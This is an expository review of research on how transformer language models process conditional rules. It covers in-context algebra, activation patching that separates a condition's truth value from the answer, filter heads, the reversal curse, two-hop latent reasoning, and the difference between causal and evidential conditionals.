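The words in these puzzles have meanings from ordinary text, even if those meanings are irrelevant to the task. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on equations such as "dc = c", written with a set of 16 symbols that have no fixed meaning. Within a sequence, the symbols stand for the elements of one or more groups, which are mathematical systems where combining any two elements gives another, like adding hours on a clock. Each sequence uses a new assignment of symbols, so the model can learn what d means only from earlier equations in the same sequence.

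The main model was almost always right, even when neither the equation in question nor its reverse had appeared before. It was also accurate on eight-element groups that the researchers had kept out of training. Besides copying answers, it had learned several ways to use the earlier equations:

| Method | Equations already read | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | ck = f | kc | f | In many groups, order doesn't matter |
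| Identity | dc = c | dp | p | d leaves other elements unchanged |
| Elimination | kk = m, kr = k | km | r | k never gives the same result with two different partners |

In the identity method, one attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity, here d. This works whichever letter is the identity. The reversal method also doesn't depend on what the letters mean, which causes mistakes in groups where order matters. The head responsible still favours the letter it finds in the reversed equation.

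The model was much worse at combining equations, which is the closest this task comes to chaining conditionals. For example, "gd = y", "xg = f" and "fd = z" together imply that xy = z. The model solved only about 60% of problems like this, compared with at least 97% for the methods in the table when it had read 50 equations. Its accuracy also collapsed on systems of equations that don't obey the laws of groups or similar structures.

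So the model learned several specialised methods, each of which works with any assignment of the letters. A language model could similarly have separate routines for "if", "only if" and "unless" that work for any subject. But all 16 symbols appeared throughout training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the methods work with new symbols, which Lazić and colleagues' transformers couldn't handle.

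### Four prompts that separate the condition from the answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B a rule with a condition that can be true or false, which the repetition puzzles and the algebra task lack. The rule is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt states the rule, then gives eight solved examples and a new number.

Patching between a prompt with the number 7 and one with 3 can't show whether an activation contains the truth of the condition or the answer, because both change. The researchers therefore added prompts in which the rule's two outputs swap places:

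| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Dog, otherwise cat | 7 | True | Dog |
| New number | Dog, otherwise cat | 3 | False | Cat |
| Swapped outputs | Cat, otherwise dog | 7 | True | Cat |
| Both changes | Cat, otherwise dog | 3 | False | Dog |

They copied the residual-stream vector at the last token from each of the other prompts into the base run, one layer at a time. The predicted answers depend on what the vector contains:

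| Prompt the vector comes from | Answer if it contains the condition's truth value | Answer if it contains the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| New number | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped outputs | Dog | Cat |
| Both changes | Cat | Dog |

The last row is the most informative because the prompt with both changes has the same answer as the base, "dog". Copying the answer would therefore have no effect, but if the vector contains "the condition is false", applying the base prompt's rule should give "cat".

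With English prompts, layers 20 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B matched the prediction for the truth value. Copying from the prompt with both changes altered the answer at least 97% of the time, and copying from the one with swapped outputs never did. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with rates of 0% and 99%. The model therefore has the truth value at the end of the prompt before it has the answer there. (The researchers counted a change only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability, so simply disrupting the model didn't count.)

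Earlier in the network, the information is in the vector at the number's position. Replacing that vector changed most answers at layers 14 and 15 but none by layer 20, when the information had already reached the last token.

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, translating everything except the numerals and the answer words. They tested three models in each language, for 18 combinations in total. They decided in advance to test the layer where changing the number had the largest effect. At that layer, copying from the prompt with both changes had to alter at least 60% of answers, and copying from the prompt with swapped outputs could alter no more than 20%.

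The results met this standard in every one of the 18 combinations except Qwen in Tamil, where the first figure was 57%. The researchers attribute this to how they chose the layer. In Qwen, copying from the new-number prompt changes almost every answer at many layers, so the choice of best layer depends on tiny differences. At layer 23, Qwen meets the standard in Tamil too. This explanation is plausible, and the main result doesn't depend on it.

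The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 4B with other answers, including "block" and "allow", and two-word phrases such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog". It also appeared in a version with three outputs, where the rule sorts numbers into three ranges.

### One test or many?

If a model has a general way of testing conditions, it should represent the truth value the same way whatever the condition is about. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested five conditions in Gemma 3 4B: whether a number is greater than 3, greater than 5, or greater than 7, whether it is in the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and whether a letter is a vowel. For each condition, copying the last token's vector from a prompt with the opposite truth value changed every answer at some layer, and nearly every answer from layer 21 onward.

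This is weaker evidence than the results from the four prompts. Changing the number or letter changes the answer as well as the truth value, so the effect could come from either. The effect was largest at layers 27 and 29 for "greater than 3" and "greater than 7". These layers contained the answer word, not the truth value, with "greater than 5".

The model could also have five separate tests that run at about the same depth. The results in six languages leave the same question open, because truth values were swapped only between prompts in the same language.

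Copying between conditions would be more informative, but Thavarasa and Sukumar note that they didn't try copying between rules with different thresholds. Copying between such rules would also test whether the vector contains the truth value or just the number. For example, 4 satisfies "greater than 3" but not "greater than 5". We could copy the vector from a prompt with 4 and the lower threshold into the base prompt. The answer would stay "dog" if the vector contained the truth value, but change to "cat" if it contained just the number. Existing evidence favours the truth value, since replacing the vector along a single learned direction produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. But that direction could partly reflect the size of the number.

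### Conditions that move from one list to another

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) copied conditions between prompts with different content. In one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B has to find the fruit in the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". At the end of the prompt, some attention heads in the middle layers, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, attend to "Peach".

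In these heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the condition ("is a fruit"), and the key at each item represents what the item is. The researchers copied the queries of 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, from one prompt into another with a different list and a different question. Even if the second prompt asked for a vehicle, the model should then name the fruit in the second list.

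They chose the 79 heads using only questions about kinds of object, then tested the same heads on other kinds of question:

| What the model had to find | Success of the swap |
|---|---|
| A kind of object | 86.3% |
| A person with a certain profession | 83.6% |
| A landmark in a certain country | 57.6% |
| A person of a certain nationality | 50.4% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4.1% |

The swap also worked across languages and list formats. It succeeded 80% of the time even when the first list contained no item of the right kind, so the queries must encode the condition rather than an answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time.

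The same attention heads can apply many conditions about what things are, but not conditions about how words sound. This is good evidence that the models learn a partial template for conditional reasoning.

Copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. In that order, the model seems to check each item as it reads it, mark the matches, and look for the mark later. To test this, the researchers replaced the items' activations with ones from neutral text, which would erase any marks. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last.

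In Thavarasa and Sukumar's prompts, the rule comes before the number, so a model can check the number as soon as it appears. This fits the early effect they found at the number's position. A model might therefore process "If the item is a fruit, say yes. The item is a peach" with a different mechanism than it uses for the same sentences in reverse order. A template could still include both mechanisms, but a researcher who tested only one order would miss one of them.

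Some tasks with a condition also don't need filter heads. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy at selecting an item to 22.5%, but its accuracy at detecting whether the list contained an item of the right kind was still 98.6%. Detection is closer to checking an antecedent such as "if there is a fruit in the list". The tasks that depend on filter heads involve selecting an item, so they don't show how a model gets from a true condition to a separate consequent.

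### A direction that works only for "dog" and "cat"

Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for that step in the layers where the answer word first appears. They used a version of distributed alignment search to find a direction that switches the answer between the rule's two outputs. It worked perfectly on new prompts about dogs and cats, so they also tried it with another pair of words and in other languages. The results for Gemma 3 4B were:

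| Where they used the direction | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| New English prompts with "dog" and "cat" | 100% |
| English prompts with "fox" and "owl" | At most 1.3% |
| Tamil prompts with "dog" and "cat" | 97–100% |
| Chinese prompts with "dog" and "cat" | 99% |

In the other two models, the rates were 100% for new dog-and-cat prompts and 0% for foxes and owls. The researchers didn't test those models across languages. The perfect scores come from only 32 prompts, but a repeat with 100 prompts in Gemma 3 4B gave 98–99%.

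Without the fox-and-owl test, it would have been easy to conclude that the direction represents "use the first output" or "use the second". But a direction that only represents the difference between the two words would also score 100%. The model's score for a word is approximately

score(word) = u(word) · h

where h is the final vector and u(word) is that word's vector in the unembedding. The model prefers "cat" to "dog" when

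(u(cat) − u(dog)) · h > 0

Changing h along u(cat) − u(dog) can therefore switch the answer without involving the rule. In a prompt about foxes and owls, the two possible answers differ along u(owl) − u(fox). If the two directions are nearly at right angles, swapping the part of h along the first copies almost nothing relevant to choosing between "fox" and "owl". The first direction still works in Tamil and Chinese because the answer words are still "dog" and "cat". More prompts with those answer words can't show whether the direction involves the rule.

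This explanation partly fits the Gemma models, where the learned direction was moderately similar to the direction separating the answers (a cosine similarity of up to 0.39). Qwen's learned direction is also tied to one pair of words, but for some other reason, since its similarity was at most 0.09.

Nothing in a search on only one pair favors a general direction, so Thavarasa and Sukumar also trained a direction on dog/cat and block/allow together, in Gemma 3 4B. It switched the answers perfectly for both pairs but still failed for fox/owl. For flag/approve, the success rate varied between 0% and 46%, depending on how many dimensions they used. "Flag" and "approve" are similar in meaning to "block" and "allow", and the partial success probably comes from that similarity rather than from a general rule for choosing outputs.

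The researchers also looked for attention heads that respond specifically to which output goes with which condition. They found no separate group, because swapping the outputs and changing the number depended on nearly the same heads. The evidence is less clear in Gemma 3 12B, where copying all the heads in the relevant layers had only 9% of the full effect, while copying ten selected heads had 58%.

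### Is the answer step general after all?

These results could mean that the models have a template only for testing conditions, with a separate routine for each pair of answers. Or the models may have a general way of choosing answers that the search missed.

The models' ordinary performance supports a general answer step. Gemma 3 4B was right more than 96% of the time when the outputs were phrases like "snow leopard" and "tree frog" or long words like "wheelbarrow" and "grasshopper". Training is very unlikely to have stored a rule linking large numbers to "snow leopard", so the model must get the answer from the prompt, using a method that works for many different words.

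The model could look up the answer in the prompt. Once the last position represents "the condition is true", an attention head could find the word that goes with a true condition and copy it. The copied vector would then represent "dog" or "fox", so any direction that separates the answers would depend on the words, but the same lookup could work for any words. Retrieval heads in the repetition puzzles are similar, since they use an abstract role to find a word, and their output mainly represents that word.

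In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found this kind of lookup in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to label sentences after a few examples with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Middle-layer heads add information about each example sentence to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, other heads compare the new sentence with this information and copy the matching label.

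Patching supports this account. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reverses the answer. In Qwen3 4B, 86% of this effect came from the "values" (the information that attention heads copy) at the label positions in nine upper layers. Changing an example sentence from one kind to the other affected the answer mainly through the "keys", which help determine where the heads attend. Where the heads attend is therefore largely separate from what they copy, so the same lookup can work with different labels.

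Thavarasa and Sukumar's prompts contain similar examples, such as "Number: 6 Output: dog". Their models could be finding examples with the same truth value and copying the output, which would produce a truth value first and an answer word later. A search at the last position, in layers where the answer word is already present, could easily miss this copying. Thavarasa and Sukumar note that they didn't examine other positions or more complicated transformations.

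The prompts weaken the study as evidence about if-then sentences, because each one contains both the rule and eight examples, and the examples alone may be enough to produce the answer. A model that ignored the word "if" and compared the new number with the examples might give the same results. The researchers could check this by removing the examples, or by including examples that contradict the rule and seeing which the model follows.

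The evidence is limited in other ways. The three models are open and have at most 12 billion parameters, so stronger systems may work differently. All the rules have the same artificial format, and each result comes from a single run. The search for a general answer step used only English prompts, apart from the transfer to Tamil and Chinese.

A more direct test would copy the whole vector from one prompt (the source) into another (the base) at the stage that contains the truth value, without searching for a direction. The source could contain "fox" and "owl" with a false condition, and the base could contain "dog" and "cat" with a true one. If the model then answered "cat", it must have combined the source's truth value with the base's answer word. If it answered "owl", the vector must have contained the answer word. To test both halves of the process at once, the source could use a condition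 about vowels and the base a condition about numbers, with no solved examples in either prompt.

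## What models infer from conditionals learned in training

A model can fail to draw a simple conclusion from a sentence in its training data, yet draw it easily when the same sentence is in the prompt. The best-known example comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset, on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The researchers then asked about each person in both orders:

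| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model was trained on sentences that gave Daphne Barrington's name first and then described her as the director of a film. It could often describe her when given her name, but it couldn't name her when given the description, and it gave her name no higher probability than a random name. Training on sentences about other people in both orders, name first and description first, didn't help. Models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt.

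*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses simplified one-layer models and traces this asymmetry to their weights, where the link from A to B can grow without the link from B to A growing too.

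### A rule with its "when" at the end

In another experiment, closer to conditionals, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. One version of the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the questions, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. They tested the models on the other 100 questions, without the instructions.

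Accuracy was above 80% when the question came first in the instruction and below 7% when the answer came first. The researchers attribute the second figure to chance.

"Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" has the form "q if p", and the test gives the model p, so the model needs only modus ponens. A general template would treat "If p, q" and "q if p" alike, but these models learned the order of the words rather than the roles of the clauses. This is direct evidence against a template for stored rules, at least in fine-tuned models from 2023.

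### A fair test for a conditional

A model is usually right not to reverse a conditional. "If the lamp is red, the door is locked" doesn't imply "If the door is locked, the lamp is red", and a model that inferred the second from the first would be affirming the consequent. By contrast, "Daphne Barrington is the director" is just as true in reverse, because it identifies one person in two ways.

What does follow is the contrapositive, "If the door is not locked, the lamp is not red". In general, the contrapositive of "if p, q" is "if not q, not p". A fair test would train a model on many conditionals, leave out their contrapositives, and see whether the model can still use them. Suppose one of the training sentences is "If the flugel is blimmed, it is zargled". With this rule absent from the prompt, the researcher could ask:

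| Question | Right answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The flugel is blimmed. Is it zargled? | Yes | Recall the consequent from the antecedent |
| The flugel is zargled. Is it blimmed? | We can't tell | Avoid treating the rule as symmetric |
| The flugel isn't zargled. Is it blimmed? | No | Recall the consequent from the antecedent and notice the conflict |
| The flugel isn't zargled. What can't it be? | Blimmed | Recall the antecedent from the consequent |

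The third and fourth questions both require modus tollens, but only the third mentions "blimmed". Even a model that could do modus tollens perfectly might fail the fourth, because the reversal curse could stop it from recalling the rule. If it also failed the third, despite getting the first right, the problem would more likely be the inference.

No study seems to have trained a model on conditionals and then tested their contrapositives without the rules in the prompt. *RobustLR* (2022) comes closest. It tested fine-tuned models on rules rewritten as contrapositives, and their performance fell by about 20%. However, the rules were in the input, so the result doesn't show how models handle rules learned in training. The study also found that the models handled negation poorly, and a contrapositive adds two negations. A test of rules learned in training would therefore need comparison questions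 with the same number of negations but no contrapositive.

### Two directions, two entries

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that training a transformer on many facts in both directions did not teach it a routine for reversing new ones. The model was trained to predict the next token on 20,000 artificial facts, with 19,800 given in both directions and 200 in only one. It saw about 990 examples of each relation and its reverse, but still got close to 0% of the missing reversals right.

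When the researchers instead hid some of the words and trained models to restore them, accuracy on these 200 reversals rose to 100% with one method and 99.5% with another. On facts about invented celebrities, the two methods reached 86.4% and 45.0%. But when training never hid the first item of a fact, the model never had to predict it, and accuracy fell to 0% with both methods.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a shared representation of a fact and its reverse. The activations for the two directions remained far apart. In the models that still predicted tokens from left to right, a linear probe couldn't distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry, though they can't rule out a nonlinear connection.

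A model trained on both a rule and its contrapositive might answer questions about each but have learned them as two separate rules. A researcher would need to leave the contrapositives of some rules out of the training data to find out whether the model had learned to derive them.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared facts learned in training with facts given in context more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in the prompt, including only a sample of the largest datasets. Most of the datasets used nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know the answers.

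| Test | Data | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from a description | 3,600 examples | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Reverse a comparison ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Worse than in the prompt | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Draw the conclusion of a syllogism | 69 pairs of premises | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
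| Reverse facts in a hierarchy of 110 categories | 2,200 short documents | Above chance | Better |
| Infer the properties of a category from its parent category alone | The same documents | Poor | Hardly better |

The first result looks worse than guessing among the four names, which would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce in training. Part of the failure is therefore a bias acquired during fine-tuning, so the score alone doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues' comparison with random names is better evidence of that.

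The syllogisms are the closest of these tests to conditional reasoning. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp, much as "if p, r" follows from "if p, q" and "if q, r". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did better than chance because word associations sometimes happen to give the right conclusion. Relying on these associations fails for most forms of syllogism. Putting the premises in the prompt helped much more than fine-tuning.

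In a category hierarchy, a model can sometimes use other stored facts to reverse a statement it has learned. For example, if it has learned that birds include eagles, sentences about eagles having wings can help it answer that eagles are birds. This may work by association rather than logic.

The researchers also had the model expand its own training data by drawing inferences in context. They gave it sentences from the dataset and asked it to write out what followed from them, including reversals. In another version, they gave it the whole dataset and asked it to draw inferences by combining one document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data and these inferences worked nearly as well on the celebrities as putting the data in the prompt, and often worked better on the hierarchy.

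This confirms that the model could draw conclusions that it didn't draw from its weights. But the added data may already state the conclusion being tested, so the fine-tuned model would only have to recall it. In that case, the method works by having the model store more separate rules, which a routine generated before training.

### Composition and comparison in a small transformer

A network trained from scratch can learn to combine stored facts, though it may take a very long time. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on atomic facts, which each state one relation, and inferred facts, which follow from two atomic ones. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply "Barack's wife was born in 1964", a kind of inference the researchers call composition.

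The main experiment used 2,000 invented entities with 20 atomic facts each, or 40,000 in all. The training data included all of these atomic facts, but 5% of them were not used in any of its inferred facts. It included about 7.2 inferred facts for each of the remaining 38,000.

After 14,000 training steps, the network was more than 99% accurate on its training data but at most 9.2% accurate on new inferences. After about 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new inferences from the 38,000 facts. But even after two million steps, it had not learned to combine the other 5% of the facts, although it had learned each of them and had a working method for combining facts.

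The amount of storage explains why longer training helped. To memorise everything, the network has to store

38,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 311,600 facts

With 18 inferred facts for each atomic fact, memorising would take 722,000 entries. The general method needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 76,000 entries, so training that favours small weights gradually shifts the network towards it. At this ratio, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new inferences before it had finished fitting its training data. For this task, the number of inferred facts the network saw per atomic fact affected how quickly it generalised relative to fitting the data. Enlarging the dataset by adding entities at the same ratio did not.

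The need for two copies also explains the failure on the remaining 5%. The lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers look up Michelle's birth year. Because information in a transformer moves only from lower to higher layers, the second fact has to be in the upper layers too. Training does not push the network to store a copy there unless the fact serves as the second step of some inference.

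Comparison doesn't have this problem. In a separate experiment, the network learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to judge which of two was older. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers compare them, so the network needs only one copy of each fact, stored in the lower layers. After long training, it could also compare entities using facts it had never seen in a comparison.

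Chaining "if p, q" and "if q, r" without writing down q is a form of composition, while checking whether two stored conditionals have the same consequent is a form of comparison. A network could therefore have a general routine for one use of conditionals but not another.

The limit on composition can be reduced. Sharing parameters between layers improved Wang and colleagues' results on the 5%. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a solution that changes only the training data, by adding examples that map each intermediate item to itself, such as Michelle to Michelle. In artificial tasks, networks trained this way can combine facts that they never saw combined. Without these examples, a network can represent Michelle in one way as an answer and in an unrelated way as the start of a new question.

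Facts stored in a network's weights can even have an advantage over facts given in the prompt. In a harder comparison task, the small network had to infer ages from known comparisons, using rules such as "if A is older than B, B is younger than A". It scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would score 33.3%. The test favours the small network, which had trained at length on this world, and the other two models date from 2023 and 2024. But it shows that a network can learn to reason flexibly from facts in its weights.

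### Combining facts in pretrained models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a similar gap in larger models. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked them where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included worked answers for 450 pairs of facts, and the test used 243 other pairs.

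The models had learned the individual facts and did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately if the two facts had been in the same training document or were together in the prompt, and often if one of the facts came from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

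The order of the facts across the layers can't fully explain these failures. If the facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed.

### How a model calls up a fact and uses it

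To explain the cases that work, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, propose that three groups of components cooperate. They call these extractive structures. Suppose a model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then has to say which language people speak in John Doe's city:

| Components | What they do |
|---|---|
| Upstream | Process "John Doe" into a signal that calls up the new fact |
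| Informative | Store the link from John Doe to Tokyo as a change in their parameters |
| Downstream | Turn Tokyo into Japanese |

The researchers identified each group of components by mixing parameters and activations from before and after fine-tuning. If a component is informative, switching it to its new parameters while the rest of the model keeps the old ones should make the right answer more likely. A downstream component should help even with its old parameters, as long as its input contains the new fact. An upstream component should matter more when the later layers have their new parameters.

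They then tested where OLMo 7B, an open language model, has to store a fact to use it in an inference. The new fact was either the first step of the inference, as with John Doe, or the second. In the second case, the model learned which person was associated with a city, and the question mentioned a landmark in that city. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

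| Layers that fine-tuning could change | First step: fact | First step: inference | Second step: fact | Second step: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Early and middle only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Late only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model could recall the facts perfectly from either part of the network, but it could use them in an inference only if they were stored in the right part. A test of recall would not have detected this difference.

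In another experiment, Feng and colleagues studied how a model learns to draw a new kind of conclusion. They invented the relations "dax" and "wug" and paired each of 20 cities with an animal. If Tokyo was paired with the tiger, people who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger. The training data included both facts for 80 people but never stated the rule. The researchers then taught the model which cities 20 new people "dax" and tested whether it could infer which animals they "wug".

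It could do so if the first 80 people's cities had come before their animals in training, or if the two kinds of sentence had been mixed. It couldn't if all the animals had come first, although it had learned the 80 people's facts equally well in that case. This supports the idea that a model learns to use a stored fact by being trained on its consequences after it knows the fact.

The researchers could also partly separate the skill from the facts. They took the change in parameters from learning the animals after the cities and added it to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from a model that had learned only the animals improved the rank only to 8.38.

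These invented relations amount to 20 unstated conditionals, such as "If someone dax Tokyo, they wug the tiger". The model applied them to new people, so it hadn't just memorised a conclusion for each person. But every city in the test had appeared in training with its animal, so the model could have produced the same result by learning 20 separate rules, one for each city.

### A fact in the wrong form

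*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a working routine can fail because of how a fact is stored. Shi taught new facts, such as a person's new citizenship, to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi then asked questions that also needed a second fact, such as who is head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new facts almost perfectly but answered only about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the questions used facts they already knew.

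To answer the second part, a model uses a representation of the country from its middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning did not move this representation closer to the new country. The model learned to output "Japan" but not to represent the person's country as Japan in the layers that the next step uses.

Shi tested this by replacing the vector at that point with the model's own representation of the new country. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on a sentence-completion version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

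Shi then added a term to the training loss that makes the two representations match. Accuracy on the original questions rose to 62–71%, although the training data contained no two-step questions, so the model must already have been able to do the second step. This doesn't show that the model uses a template for the second step, because looking up Japan's head of state requires only one stored association.

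*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert facts, which a model can recall but not use for new inferences. How easily a linear probe could read a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact was active or inert than recall was. The inferences in this study are statistical, so unlike modus ponens, they can have true premises and a false conclusion.

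### Rules learned from examples

So far, information in the weights has seemed less flexible than information in the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* found the opposite in small transformers. Its test is like learning these examples and then meeting a lamp that is green and round:

| Lamp | Door |
|---|---|
| Red, round | Locked |
| Red, square | Locked |
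| Green, square | Open |

In the examples, colour alone predicts whether the door is open or locked, so a model that has learned this simple rule should answer "open". A model that compares whole lamps should choose each answer about half the time, because the new lamp has the same colour as one paired with an open door and the same shape as one paired with a locked door.

The experiment tested small transformers on pairs of vectors. They always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but compared whole examples when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule when tested with colour and shape words in the prompt, while one with 1 billion hardly did. The small transformers also learned to follow rules from examples in the prompt after training on prompts that required it.

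This is consistent with the reversal curse. The transformer that learned the examples in training used them for the same task as before, labelling objects. Reversal requires using the information in a way the model was never trained to. Weights can therefore hold a simple, general rule that works in only one direction.

In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied rules that allow an action only under certain conditions. For example, a gripper can't pick up a block if another block is on top of it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on records of actions and their results. The test prompt described a new situation but gave neither the rules nor the records, so the model had to combine a stored rule with a fact from the prompt.

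More varied situations in training improved accuracy, but more varied rules reduced it. Increasing the number of distinct starting examples from 50 to 1,600, with the same number of training steps, raised accuracy at identifying possible actions from 39.0% to 61.8%. When the number of action types increased from 5 to 20, that accuracy fell from 88.1% to 65.1%. Accuracy at predicting results fell from 98.7% to 47.7%, even though the questions were the same and concerned only the original five types.

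In Li and Webb's repetition puzzles, models trained on more rules learned a more abstract mechanism. But all of those rules depended on comparing words, whereas each new action has its own conditions and effects. With a fixed amount of training, adding action types also leaves fewer examples of each. Adding rules may help a model learn a shared routine only when the rules have enough in common.

How well the model applied the rules also depended on the length of its training sequences. Trained only on sequences of 16 actions, it predicted the final state correctly 64.4% of the time, averaged over several lengths. Trained on sequences of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions, it scored 99.0%. Most of the improvement was on the shorter sequences. An action's effect doesn't depend on how many actions came before it, so a model that had learned a fully general rule from long sequences shouldn't have had trouble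 with short ones.

### When a stored rule is available for reasoning

Models can apply rules stored in their weights to new facts in the prompt. But the process they use for rules in the prompt doesn't automatically work on everything they have stored. The model has to retrieve the stored rule in a form, and at a layer, that the next reasoning step can use. Ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a model to state a fact without making that fact usable in the next step.

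Even when a model correctly applies a rule it learned in training, it may not be using the same routine it uses for a rule in the prompt. The attention heads that find a rule in the prompt attend to words at earlier positions, and a stored rule has no position in the prompt. Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first step of an inference is stored largely in feed-forward networks. The model could still use the same later steps for both kinds of rule, such as comparing a fact with a condition, but none of these experiments tests that.

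Written reasoning is a more reliable way to make a stored rule available, because writing the rule down puts it in the model's context, where the model can apply it like a rule given in a prompt. This is probably why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two facts when they reasoned in writing but not in a single step. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests another approach, retrieving relevant past experiences so that a model can use them more flexibly than what it has stored in its weights.

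Written reasoning helps only if the model can recall the rule. Suppose a model was trained on "If a flugel is blimmed, it is zargled." Asked whether a flugel that isn't zargled is blimmed, the model could use the word "blimmed" to recall the rule, write it down, and apply modus tollens. If the question mentions only that the flugel isn't zargled, the model may fail to recall the rule because of the reversal curse, even if it could reason from the rule correctly.

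## Conditional sentences and knowledge of causes

A model could apply every conditional correctly and still be wrong about what causes what. "If p, q" tells us that q holds when p does, but it doesn't tell us why. Three common reasons are:

| Kind of conditional | Example | Why q holds when p does | What happens if someone makes p true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | If you heat the ice, it melts. | p brings q about. | q follows. |
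| Evidential | If the barometer falls, a storm is coming. | p is a sign of q. | q is no more likely than before. |
| Definitional | If a figure is a triangle, it has three sides. | p includes q by definition. | q is true too, but it isn't a separate effect. |

An evidential conditional can even have an effect as its antecedent and the cause as its consequent. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* that if water freezes, the temperature is below zero, but the freezing doesn't cause the cold. Modus ponens and modus tollens work the same way for all three kinds of conditional, so a template for "if" can work without distinguishing them.

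### Moving the needle

A barometer's needle falls when the air pressure drops, and a drop in pressure also tends to bring a storm. Suppose the pressure drops on 20 days out of 100, and the needle falls on exactly those days. A storm follows on 18 of them, and on 4 of the other 80 days. Someone who sees the needle fall should expect a storm with probability 18/20, or 90%.

Now suppose that someone picks a day at random and pushes the needle down. This is an intervention, a change that sets one thing from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves everything else to follow as normal. The usual notation for an intervention is "do":

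P(storm | needle falls) = 18/20 = 90%  
P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 22/100 = 22%

The second figure is just the overall rate of storms, because pushing the needle has no effect on the air.

A person can validly infer a storm from a fallen barometer needle and still hold the mistaken causal belief that pushing the needle down would bring one. "If the needle falls, a storm is coming" is false on most days when someone pushes the needle, so modus ponens then leads from a false premise to a false conclusion. A reader cannot tell from the sentence's form that it is false on those days.

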